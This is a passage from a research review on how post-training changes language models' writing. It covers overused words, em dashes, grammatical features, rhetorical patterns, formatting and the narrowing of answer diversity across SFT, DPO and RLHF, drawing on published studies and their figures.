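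*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts 2,787 uses of "one of the most" in its larger collection of model text and 870 in the human one. More generally, any three words are followed by a wider variety of fourth words in the human text than in the model text. The study attributes both the thin content and the flat style of model prose to this lack of variety. But it compares model text with human text, so the phrase may have been just as common in model text before post-training.

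*AI Brown and AI Koditex* includes continuations of the same 500 English samples by the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B, a model about fifty times larger than those in the six-family study. Counting idioms in the two sets of continuations would be a better test of whether idioms become more common after post-training in a model of that size.

Figurative language is harder to count, and the closest thing to a measurement comes from a study by the marketing agency Graphite. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 written by nine chat models on the same topics. One of its scores is for "mannered prose", Anthropic's term for writing that uses metaphor and flourish instead of plain statement. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores from an update of the study. The human articles scored 6.65, compared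 with 7.91 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 16.75 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 10.57 for its successor, Opus 5.5.

Claude Opus 5 assigned these scores to articles on 1,000 of the topics, so they depend on one model's idea of metaphor. It did not favour its own writing, since it gave its own articles the highest metaphor score of the four. A simple count supports the ratings. Druck found that Opus 5 used comparisons of the form "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as the human writers. Frequent figurative language therefore seems to be specific to particular chat models, since Astra uses only slightly more of it than people do.

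### What becomes rarer

Words that take up more of the text leave a smaller share for others. In the six-family study, some of the largest falls were in words that the base models had overused. In the chat models, "result" and "also" were both less than 4.4 points above the human level.

Medical abstracts contain hardly any slang, so these experiments can't show whether post-training removes it. The evidence on informal language comes from comparing chat models with people. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* summarises work by the linguist Karolina Rudnicka, who finds that chat models avoid slang, colloquial language and forms such as "gonna" and "wanna". *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) identifies frequent items that occur in only one of the two kinds of text. "Haven't"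 and "a couple dozen" occurred only in the human articles, which also had more direct language, such as commands and "at your own risk". The models still used some contractions, including "won't" and "that's".

Models differ widely in how often they use contractions. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave six recent models the same prompts about climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation. Rates ranged from a little over 1,200 contractions per million words to over 30,000, about 25 times as many. A general claim that chat models avoid contractions can't be right if the models differ this much. One of the six, Olmo 3 7B, has a public base version, so researchers could check how post-training affected its use of contractions.

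Obscenities should show one of the clearest drops in frequency, since developers train chat models not to produce offensive text. But nobody seems to have published a count comparing matched base and chat models.

### How the telltale words change between versions

Companies replace their chat models every few months, and the overused words change with them. Juzek and Ward saw this in 2024, when they gave the summaries they had used with ChatGPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4o mini. "Delves" fell from 183 uses per million words to 23, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365 and "underscores" from 60 to 1,049. Together with "underscoring", these forms averaged about one use for every two 200-word abstracts. Juzek and Ward offered several possible reasons, including deliberate intervention by OpenAI, raters who had grown tired of the old words, and side effects of their own method.

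In May 2025, Prospect (2025) still named "delve", "crucial" and "unlock" as favourites of chatbots in general. For *How to spot AI writing* (2026), published on 30 July, The Economist had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write their own versions of its articles, and compared 1.2 million words of human and model text. The models no longer overused "delve", and "tapestry" had become less common. They now favoured "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences", along with scientific terms such as "parameter" and "methodology", but the word they overused most was "and".

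The Economist's own prose is unusual, so it also compared the model texts with writing from three American news organisations and extracts from novels. But the prompts were still AI-generated summaries of the articles, so any word that the summarising model overused was already in the prompts, and the other models may have repeated it.

By September, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) had also listed "load-bearing", "genuinely" and "smoking gun" as words that made text sound like AI, in *How do we know if writing is AI?*. The list was an economist's impression, without counts, but Graphite's figures support including "genuinely". Franzen reports that Claude Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 came out later that month, so "genuinely" was already becoming a sign of an older model.

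Graphite's study, the most detailed on current models, defines a "tell" as a word, phrase or pattern that meets a minimum frequency and that a model uses at least twice as often as the human writers. Druck reports nearly 13,000 tells across the nine models. Two collections of human articles would also differ by a factor of two on some phrases, so the total matters less than the comparisons between models. About 65% of the tells were tells for only one company's models. GPT-6 Astra's included "rather than" and "not simply", Claude Opus 5's included superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro's, from Google, included "furthermore", which also became more common in the small open models. Much of what people call AI vocabulary may therefore be specific to ChatGPT. Rudnicka and Juzek cite a 2025 survey of 44 studies of AI-generated text, only 15 of which used more than one model family.

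Successive versions from one company differ nearly as much. Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two shared only 45% of their combined tells. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Some of these habits are odd. For example, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 used the word "goblin" unusually often.

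Use of the em dash has changed fastest. It was long the best-known sign of AI writing, and the Star Tribune reports that OpenAI posted a joking apology for "ruining the em dash". In July 2026, The Economist found that only Claude still used more em dashes than human writers. Graphite found that Claude Opus 5 used them at about the human rate. The findings probably differ because Graphite compared the model with different human texts. With Opus 5.5, the rate then fell from 2.92 per thousand words to 0.015, or about one in 67,000 words. GPT-6 Astra's rate is 88% below that of human writers before ChatGPT. A text full of em dashes is now more likely to come from a person or an older model than from Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

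Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often. The total number of tells fell only slightly, from 2,666 for Opus 5 to 2,548 for Opus 5.5.

Graphite measured the distance between each model's word frequencies and those of human articles. For Claude, the distance fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, but for GPT it rose from 0.101 for Sol to 0.109 for Astra. These figures support The Economist's conclusion that AI prose becomes more like human prose with every update for Claude, but not for GPT. Yet Astra uses the best-known telltale words, such as "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than people do, so a reader who looks only for those words would think its vocabulary more human than it is.

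Neither The Economist nor Graphite had base versions of these models to compare with, so their figures can't isolate the effect of post-training. A change from one version to the next may also come from new pretraining data.

The em dash is the most plausible case of deliberate training. Em dashes are common in human text, so a change in the pretraining corpus alone is unlikely to explain a 99% drop between two versions of a model. The Star Tribune reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to leave them out when a user asks. Druck told Franzen that he suspects developers test for well-known tells and try to remove them. His data fit that guess, because the 11 best-known tells became 21 to 50% weaker across the three companies' models while thousands of lesser-known ones remained.

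Post-training can remove em dashes in an open model too, according to the one available before-and-after count. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compares essays on ten topics written by the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the chat model used none in 9,241. Four dashes are far too few to estimate a rate, but the result doesn't support the idea that post-training always makes em dashes more common.

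## How do grammar, rhetoric and layout change?

Post-training changes a chat model's sentence structure as well as its vocabulary. The quality of the evidence varies by feature. Researchers have compared the grammar of chat models with that of their base models, but only within Meta's Llama family. They have counted recurring sentence patterns and the "not X but Y" figure only in models that had already had some post-training. The few comparisons of headings and lists between base and chat models are small, and their results conflict.

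### Participles, nominalizations and passives

For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 English texts from six genres: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They took about 1,000 words from each text, gave each model the first half, and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, which they compared with the second half. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and the base and chat versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some models refused or gave unusable answers for some texts, which left 8,290 that all six had continued.

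Reinhart and colleagues then counted 66 of Biber's features. The table gives some of those that best separated the models from people, with GPT-4o's rate relative to the human one:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | The council rejected the plan, *citing its cost*. | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | *That the plan failed* surprised nobody. | 2.6 times |
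| Nominalization | The *rejection* caused *disappointment*. | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | She spoke with *warmth and precision*. | 1.9 times |
| Agentless passive | The plan *was rejected*. | about half |
| Clausal coordination | The plan failed, *and the mayor resigned*. | less often |
| Downtoner | The plan *barely* survived. | more often |

Cohen's d, which measures the average gap relative to the variation between texts, is similar for participial clauses (1.38) and nominalizations (1.23). The ratio is much higher for participial clauses, but people use far fewer of them to begin with.

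All four chat models used participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate and nominalizations at 1.5 to 2 times. These constructions pack a lot of information into few clauses, which suits a research paper, but the chat models also used them when they continued blogs and film scripts. The Llama base models stayed much closer to the human rates.

Some differences, however, do not come from post-training. All the Llama models, base and chat, joined clauses with "and" more often than people did and used fewer downtoners. The two GPT-4o models did the opposite.

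Reinhart and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish human text from each model's text using only these features. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can pick up unusual combinations of features, was typically right 93 to 98% of the time. A simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each feature did about as well on the chat models but reached only about 75% on the Llama base models, where guessing would give 50%. So chat models overuse or underuse particular features enough for a simple sum to detect, while base models differ from people more in how they combine features.

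Model size made little difference. When a classifier had to pick a text's source from seven possibilities, most of its errors were between larger and smaller versions of the same kind of model.

The vocabulary results come from the same texts. These are the five most overused words for three of the models, with their rates relative to human use:

| GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B chat | Llama 3 70B base |
|---|---|---|
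| camaraderie (162) | unease (63) | bananas (31) |
| tapestry (155) | palpable (47) | paperback (30) |
| intricate (119) | continuation (29) | bam (26) |
| underscore (107) | shoutout (28) | Verona (25) |
| unspoken (102) | intricate (27) | filth (19) |

The base model's list seems to reflect what its texts happened to be about. The smaller base model's top word was "Deborah", mostly because a single text repeated it 308 times. "Continuation" is also an artefact, since the Llama chat models sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text". But "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, so its frequency can't be due to a few odd documents.

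Most of the words the chat models overuse would be unremarkable in a novel, but they stand out because the models also use them in news and academic prose. They are quite different from the "furthermore" and "crucial" that Juzek and colleagues found in medical abstracts, so the words that end up on a list of AI words depend heavily on the genre tested. The Llama chat models also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. Post-training is the likely cause, since the base models' word choice was generally closer to the human texts.

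Nieth and colleagues object that having a model continue a human sample mainly tests what it learned in pretraining. This makes the chat models' result more striking, because they drifted into their own style even though they had a human example to continue. Nieth and colleagues' own test used descriptions instead. The model that came closest to human writing varied with the kind of text, and larger models were not reliably better.

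### Which dimensions move

A list of features doesn't show whether a text has moved from one kind of writing towards another, but Biber's dimensions can. Milička and colleagues scored models' continuations of 500 English and 676 Czech texts. Their benchmark compares a model's average miss on each dimension *d* with the drift between the two human parts:

b_d = average(human second part − model's text) / SE(human second part − human first part)

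SE is the standard error, the uncertainty in an average, and it shrinks as the number of texts grows. With 676 texts, a score of 26 on a Czech dimension therefore means that the model missed by an average of about one standard deviation of the usual human drift (√676 = 26), not by 26 times that drift.

Most models moved the English texts in the same direction on three of the six dimensions:

- From involved to informational writing.
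- From reference that depends on the situation ("she left it there yesterday") to explicit reference ("she left the report, which the council had requested, in the archive").
- From abstract to non-abstract style.

This fits the feature counts well, because Biber lists nominalizations and phrasal coordination among the marks of explicit reference, and agentless passives among the marks of abstract style. The two experiments seem to have found much the same shift in different collections of text. The models did fairly well on the narrative dimension and on the one that separates unplanned from carefully integrated prose.

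The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human writing overall. Its total distance from the human second parts was comparable to the distance between the two human parts. OpenAI's old davinci-002 did especially well on explicit reference, where most other models failed, but it shifted significantly on the involved, narrative and persuasive dimensions. Llama's chat version failed badly on some texts and seemed to write them all in the same way, with scores of about −30 on the involved–informational dimension and 7.5 on the persuasive one.

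Milička and colleagues also treat the completion version of GPT-3.5 Turbo as a base model, and report that the chat version moved fiction much further than news or academic prose. But *AI Brown and AI Koditex* describes that completion version as instruction-tuned, so this compares two post-trained models. Davinci-002 has no matching chat version in the study, so Llama 3.1 is the only true pair of base and chat models.

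All the matched evidence on grammar therefore comes from Llama models. They were the exception in the six-family study of vocabulary, so their grammar may be unrepresentative too.

The Czech texts can't settle the matter, because neither davinci-002 nor Llama produced usable Czech. They do show that chat models imitate style much worse in Czech than in English. The best total score in Czech, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, and the worst English scores were barely higher. The Czech test had more texts and more dimensions, which would raise the total by about a third for the same shift, too little to explain the gap.

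### Two generations under a formal grammar

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed description of English than Biber's. The English Resource Grammar is a hand-built computer grammar that distinguishes about 300 constructions and 1,400 types of word, and can assign a complete structure to about 94% of well-edited sentences. The study applied it to the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles and to paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and first three words.

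The older models were base models released by 2023: four sizes of LLaMA, plus Falcon and Mistral. The newer ones were chat models: three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral and GPT-4o. For each source, Gude and colleagues calculated the Shannon index:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the share of all constructions that belong to type *i*. The index is higher when a text uses more types and uses them more evenly. The journalists' constructions were the most varied, followed by those of the base models and then the chat models. For types of word, the base models were more varied than the journalists, and the chat models were again much less varied. Post-training can't explain the whole gap in constructions between the journalists and the chat models, because the base models' constructions were already less varied than the journalists'.

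Sentence length changed even more clearly:

| Source | Average sentence, in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| New York Times, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Chat models, 2025 | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% |

Nearly a third of journalists' sentences are short, while the chat models wrote hardly any short ones. But the chat models' long sentences were simpler than their length suggests. Parsing sentences of 36 to 40 tokens with the grammar took 30 seconds of computing time for the 2025 journalists' text and 17 to 25 seconds for the chat models' text. The base models' text took 24 to 30 seconds, about the same as the 2023 journalists' text.

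The chat models used more participial clauses, such as "killing all on board", and more nouns with a modifier in front, such as "historical epics", than the journalists did. The journalists used more names, measurements and reporting verbs like "said". Gude and colleagues suspect that training against false statements has made the newer models avoid specifics.

Their design can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from other differences between the generations. The newer models come partly from different families, and some had trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, compared with 1 to 1.5 trillion for the older models with published figures. The prompts also differed. The older models continued a headline and three words, while the newer ones were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences. That instruction alone could have removed most of the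 fragments.

Mistral 7B is the closest thing to a matched pair. Its average sentence grew from 18.4 to 25.9 tokens, and its share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4%. But the model version, chat training and prompt all changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Running the public base versions of Qwen 2.5 on the 2025 headlines would be a much better test. The study is good evidence that recent chat models write more uniform news prose than older base models, but it gives only weak evidence about the cause.

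### Recurring sentence templates

In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) define a template as a sequence of parts of speech that is among the most frequent in a set of texts. For example, "a quiet film about a lonely boy" and "a sharp rise in the average rent" have the same sequence. When chat models summarised film reviews, on average 95% of the summaries contained at least one six-word template, compared with 38% of the human texts. The human figure is the average of 46% for human summaries and 29% for the reviews themselves.

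Part of this gap comes from the length of the summaries. The chat version of OLMo 7B produced 0.041 templates per token, almost the same as the 0.040 in the human summaries. Llama 3 70B produced 0.151, so length alone doesn't explain its higher rate. The gap also depends on genre. In reviews of medical evidence, which follow a fixed format, 83% of the human texts contained a template, compared with 88% of the models' texts.

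Shaib and colleagues conclude that models learn templates in pretraining. In a 10-billion-token sample of OLMo's corpus, they listed the 50,000 most common six-word sequences of parts of speech. The list contained 75% of the chat model's templates but only 34% of other sequences chosen at random. By the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, the model was already better at predicting text that fitted the templates than at predicting other text.

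This shows that the base model had the templates available, but not how often it used them. A sequence counts as a template because it is frequent, so one would expect it to be on a list of frequent English sequences. All the summaries came from models with some post-training, so it remains open whether post-training makes a model use its templates more often. A simple test would be to generate the same summaries with OLMo's base model, prompted with a few examples.

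### "Not X but Y"

Chat models have a reputation for sentences such as "this is not a course but a journey". The classical name for this kind of self-correction is epanorthosis. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted it in texts by three sizes of Claude and in human texts of seven genres:

| Genre | Human, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
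| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |

Only the overuse in speeches and the underuse in informal answers were statistically significant, and Boggia notes that neither would remain so after correcting for seven tests. The human speeches include Lincoln's and Jefferson's, so the comparison mixes the effect of who wrote a speech with the effect of when it was written.

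The detector's errors are a bigger problem. When Boggia checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of its hits in model text were real, but only 17% of those in human text were, because "not" and "but" often have nothing to do with self-correction there. If the English version makes errors at the same rates, the true figures for informal answers would be about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for Claude, and the underuse would practically disappear. In speeches, Claude's overuse would grow from about 2 times the human rate to about 11 times. These estimates are rough because the English detector's accuracy is unknown, but they are a reason to doubt the underuse more than the overuse.

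Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* that the rate of "rather than" in papers on language processing rose from 0.13 per thousand words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. The rate of "X, not Y" rose about tenfold after correction for false hits. "Instead of" became rarer, so the increase did not extend to every kind of contrast.

Many of the 2026 authors probably wrote with a model's help, so Zamaraeva and colleagues also had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019. Recent commercial models used "rather than" much more often than GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024. The rate per thousand words was 0.11 in the original papers, 0.08 for GPT-4o, 1.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.98 for GPT-6 Sol. Recent Claude models used the phrase in nearly every paper, but less often than the two Sol models.

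This comparison also lacks a base model, but it includes Tülu 3 8B after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. Each version used "rather than" in only a minority of its papers, and the final version used it no more than the SFT version did. Boggia thinks preference tuning is probably the main cause of the "not X but Y" habit. The Tülu result shows that preference tuning doesn't have to produce such a habit, but it could still be the main cause in Claude or GPT, whose preference data is private.

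### Headings and lists

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human raters and GPT-4 both prefer answers with lists and bold text, so one would expect post-training to add them. Mahapatra's figures for OLMo-1B suggest that it does. The chat version used headings at about 2,100 times the corpus rate. The base version averaged 8 times the corpus rate across 24 features. If that is a plain average, its ratio for headings was at most 24 × 8 = 192, even if every other feature was at zero, so headings became at least about 11 times as common.

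*The Last Fingerprint* reports the opposite for Llama 3.1 8B. It counts Markdown, the plain-text symbols that mark headings, lists and bold type. In ten essays each, the base model produced 28 of these marks and the chat model produced 5. Most of the 28 could come from one output written as a web page full of bullet points, since a base model may well treat a request for an essay as the start of such a page. Still, the result shows that a model can learn Markdown in pretraining. Post-training may change when the model uses it, and a request can too. When told to write only flowing prose, 11 of 12 chat models used no Markdown, and the other used very little.

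The most careful experiment, in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), covers only preference tuning. The researchers trained two small models with DPO on about 31,000 human judgements. When only one of two answers contained Markdown, the raters chose it about 73% of the time. Yet the share of answers with Markdown rose only from 56.0% to 56.7% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 58.3% to 61.8% in the smaller one, both within the variation between training runs. The raters favoured long answers about as strongly as Markdown, and DPO made the two models' answers 68 and 96 tokens longer.

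So raters' preference for a style doesn't necessarily make a model use it more. But both models were finished chat models before the experiment began, and more than half of their answers already contained Markdown, so their developers may have trained them to use most of that Markdown earlier. The measure also counts an answer with one bold word the same as one made entirely of bullet points, so it can't detect an increase in formatting within each answer.

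## Do answers become less varied, and at which stage?

Post-training also narrows the range of answers that a model gives to one prompt. Several studies have found this, but they attribute it to different stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work that points to DPO in storytelling, reward-based training in other creative tasks, and SFT in reasoning.

### The early evidence against RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained Meta's base model LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. They used SFT on posts with existing summaries, then RLHF with a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. They then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in both wording and meaning than the SFT model's. The two models had about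 the same contradiction score.

The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also more alike, though by a much smaller margin. As a control, Kirk and colleagues had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Across posts, the selected summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries. So which summaries the reward model scores highly can't explain the whole drop, and some of it must come from training the model to raise those scores.

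When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, the summaries of each post became even less varied and their quality fell, although a stronger penalty should preserve variety by holding the model closer to its SFT version.

The diversity comparison measured how much variety RLHF removed after SFT. It didn't include a base model, so it can't show how much SFT had already removed, or that RLHF alone narrows a model's answers.

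The result also held only for summaries. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF models that followed general instructions, and they suggest this may be because their measures suit short texts. The training data may also explain it. The SFT model for summaries learned from text by many Reddit users, while the answers used to train the instruction-following SFT model were all generated by one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. SFT may therefore have left little variety for RLHF to remove in the second case.

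Later work looked at more of the training pipeline. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and of its complete outputs. Karouzos and colleagues also included the base model and two different sets of post-training data in their comparison.

### Three routes from one base model

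Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested topics. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and most tasks had about 500 prompts. The checkpoints were the base model, three from the Think (reasoning) route, three from the Instruct (direct-answer) route, and six called RL-Zero, which were trained from the base model with RLVR, without SFT or DPO.

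The table shows the change in semantic diversity (average embedding distance) at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level:

| Route | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The −38 in the Instruct row is the net effect of two rounds of SFT, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. Think's SFT cut diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and Instruct's SFT then raised it to 62%.

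SFT removed most of the diversity with one dataset and restored some of it with another, which is good evidence for the view of Karouzos and colleagues that the data matters more than the method. Two related reasoning models wrote Think's SFT answers, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. A model trained to reproduce the answers of two similar models will end up with a narrow range of its own. Karouzos and colleagues explain the difference at the DPO stage in the same way. Think's preferred and rejected answers were both close to what it already wrote, so training on them changed little, while Instruct still had a wider range for DPO to reduce.

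But the two routes differ in much more than the number of teachers. Instruct's SFT data also left out the reasoning traces and added examples of calling software functions, and its DPO data included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from each other, or from the effect of retraining a model whose answers had already become less varied. Training the base model directly on the Instruct data would show whether broader data prevents the loss of variety or only reverses part of it.

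In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side in everyday questions about cultural values, for example individualism over collectivism. They used SFT on three models, DPO on one of them and RLHF on another. With all three methods, the trained side came to dominate the model's answers, even in areas of life that the training questions had not covered. One-sided data can therefore narrow a model's answers with any of these methods. The data was one-sided by design, though, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary mixture of training examples would narrow them.

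### The averages hide a split between tasks

Averaged over all 15 tasks, the two Olmo routes seem to lose diversity at different stages. The pattern depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | −56 | −7 | −47 | −15 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
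| Real users' requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | −37 | −44 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | −39 | +21 |

On the first four tasks, which are closest to what people ask a chatbot, both routes had lost about half or more of their diversity by the end of SFT. DPO's large effect on the Instruct route comes mainly from six other tasks, including the two kinds of news summary, where it removed 42 to 63 points.

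At least part of the variety that DPO removed from the CNN/DailyMail summaries must have been variety among bad summaries. A judge model rated the Instruct SFT model's summaries above the reference summaries only 20% of the time. After DPO, that figure rose to 95%.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but most of them didn't become much better than the base model, and a model that has hardly changed will keep most of its variety. They solved 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and the judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's.

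The 93% figure is also an average over six models, three of which lost roughly half of their diversity on everyday instructions. One of the three was the variant trained on general rewards. The judge preferred its answers to the base model's in 77% of comparisons, and its diversity score of 0.155 was close to the finished Think model's 0.146. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make answers much less varied once it starts to improve them. But the variant trained to follow precise instructions lost almost as much diversity, and the judge preferred its answers in only 33% of comparisons, so improvement isn't the whole explanation.

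### The same question in OLMo 2

Khoriaty and colleagues followed an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, through all four stages, using the surprisal-based score described earlier. They drew ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1.0 and, for each prompt, cut the answers from all four models to the same length. This left 150 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and 39 from NoveltyBench, a benchmark for varied answers.

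| Stage | AlpacaEval | NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total fall on AlpacaEval and nearly two thirds on NoveltyBench. RLVR adds almost nothing. Khoriaty and colleagues had predicted that DPO would lower the score because raters tend to favour typical text, and it did, but by much less than SFT. (They call all their predicted drops significant, while their table prints a p-value of 1.0 for the DPO drop on AlpacaEval. Given the size of the drop and the number of prompts, this is probably a misprint.)

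This is the same order as on the open-ended tasks in Olmo 3, with a different measure and a higher temperature. The percentages aren't comparable because bits per byte and embedding distance have different scales.

The gap between the base and SFT models may be somewhat inflated because the base model received the bare prompt, while the later models received it in the chat format they had trained on. Some of the variety that SFT removed therefore probably came from continuations of the prompt that weren't answers. The score gives less weight to implausible text, but a fluent continuation on another subject could still raise it. The answers were at most 100 tokens long, so the test provides little evidence about whether longer answers diverge after that point.

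Even so, the two Olmo studies differ from Kirk and colleagues' account in that, on open-ended prompts, the Olmo models lost the most variety before preference tuning began. Preference tuning can still remove a lot of variety when a model's answers remain varied after SFT, as may have happened with the Reddit summaries.

### Do the words converge as well as the meanings?

Karouzos and colleagues think, roughly, that post-training makes a model's answers more similar in meaning but not in wording. For example, "Time carries everyone along like a river" and "we drift downstream through the years" have almost no words in common, but both compare time to a river. Average semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score, which estimates the number of effectively different answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Lexical diversity,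 measured by EAD, stayed level or rose on most tasks.

The fall in semantic diversity is well supported. It appears on all 15 tasks and is slightly larger when the base model runs at its recommended temperature of 1.0, where its semantic diversity is 0.37.

The rise in lexical diversity is much less certain. At temperature 0.6, EAD averages 0.43 for the base model and about 0.58 for each of the finished Think and Instruct models. At its recommended settings, the base model scores 0.51, which closes more than half of the gap. Think then scores higher than the base model on eight tasks instead of ten.

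The repetition loops described earlier may explain much of what remains, especially since Karouzos and colleagues let every model write up to 32,768 tokens. Consistent with this, the base model's EAD scores are lowest, between 0.23 and 0.31, on the four tasks with the longest average outputs across the 13 models: writing stories, discussing contested topics, responding to real users' requests and predicting what a program does. Three of these tasks also show the largest gains in EAD after post-training.

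On tasks with shorter outputs, the wording often did become less varied:

| Task | Base, temperature 0.6 | Base, temperature 1.0 | Think, temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Contested topics | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Everyday instructions | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| School mathematics | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The other studies also provide evidence against a general rise in diversity. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF lowered both EAD and semantic diversity at temperature 1. Khoriaty and colleagues report that EAD and their own score show the same loss of diversity in OLMo 2, though they don't give the average EAD for each stage. The answers they compared were short and matched in length, so repetitive loops were less likely to affect the results. Gude and colleagues found that chat models used a narrower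 range of grammatical constructions.

Wording still converges less than meaning. Judging by their EAD, the Think model's stories are not copies of one another, but by the Vendi score they amount to only 2.6 different stories, compared with 6.9 for the base model. The evidence doesn't establish that post-training makes a model's wording more varied than that of a base model that isn't repeating itself.

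In the Think model, RLVR slightly increased semantic diversity on most tasks but lowered EAD, a measure of lexical diversity, on nearly all of them, so the two can move separately. In Instruct, semantic diversity fell during RLVR, although neither model was trained with a KL penalty at that stage. The lack of a penalty may have let Think return to kinds of answer that SFT had suppressed, but it doesn't explain why the two models differed. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that they differed because Think had almost no diversity left to lose when RLVR began.

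### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer?

If a model gives five different answers to a sum, at least four are wrong. Losing that kind of variety is an improvement. For six tasks that a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic diversity twice, first among all 16 answers and then among the correct ones only:

| Task | All answers, base → Think | Correct answers, base → Think |
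|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.051 | 0.135 → 0.050 |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.122 | 0.145 → 0.091 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 |

On GSM8K, diversity fell by 0.121 among all answers and by 0.085 among correct ones. By a simple comparison of these drops, about 70% of the loss was a real narrowing in how the model gave the right answer, and the rest came from removing mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues report a somewhat lower share for mathematics, attributing 57 to 64% of the loss to real narrowing. Their share is 83% for precise instructions, and for programming problems it is 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval.

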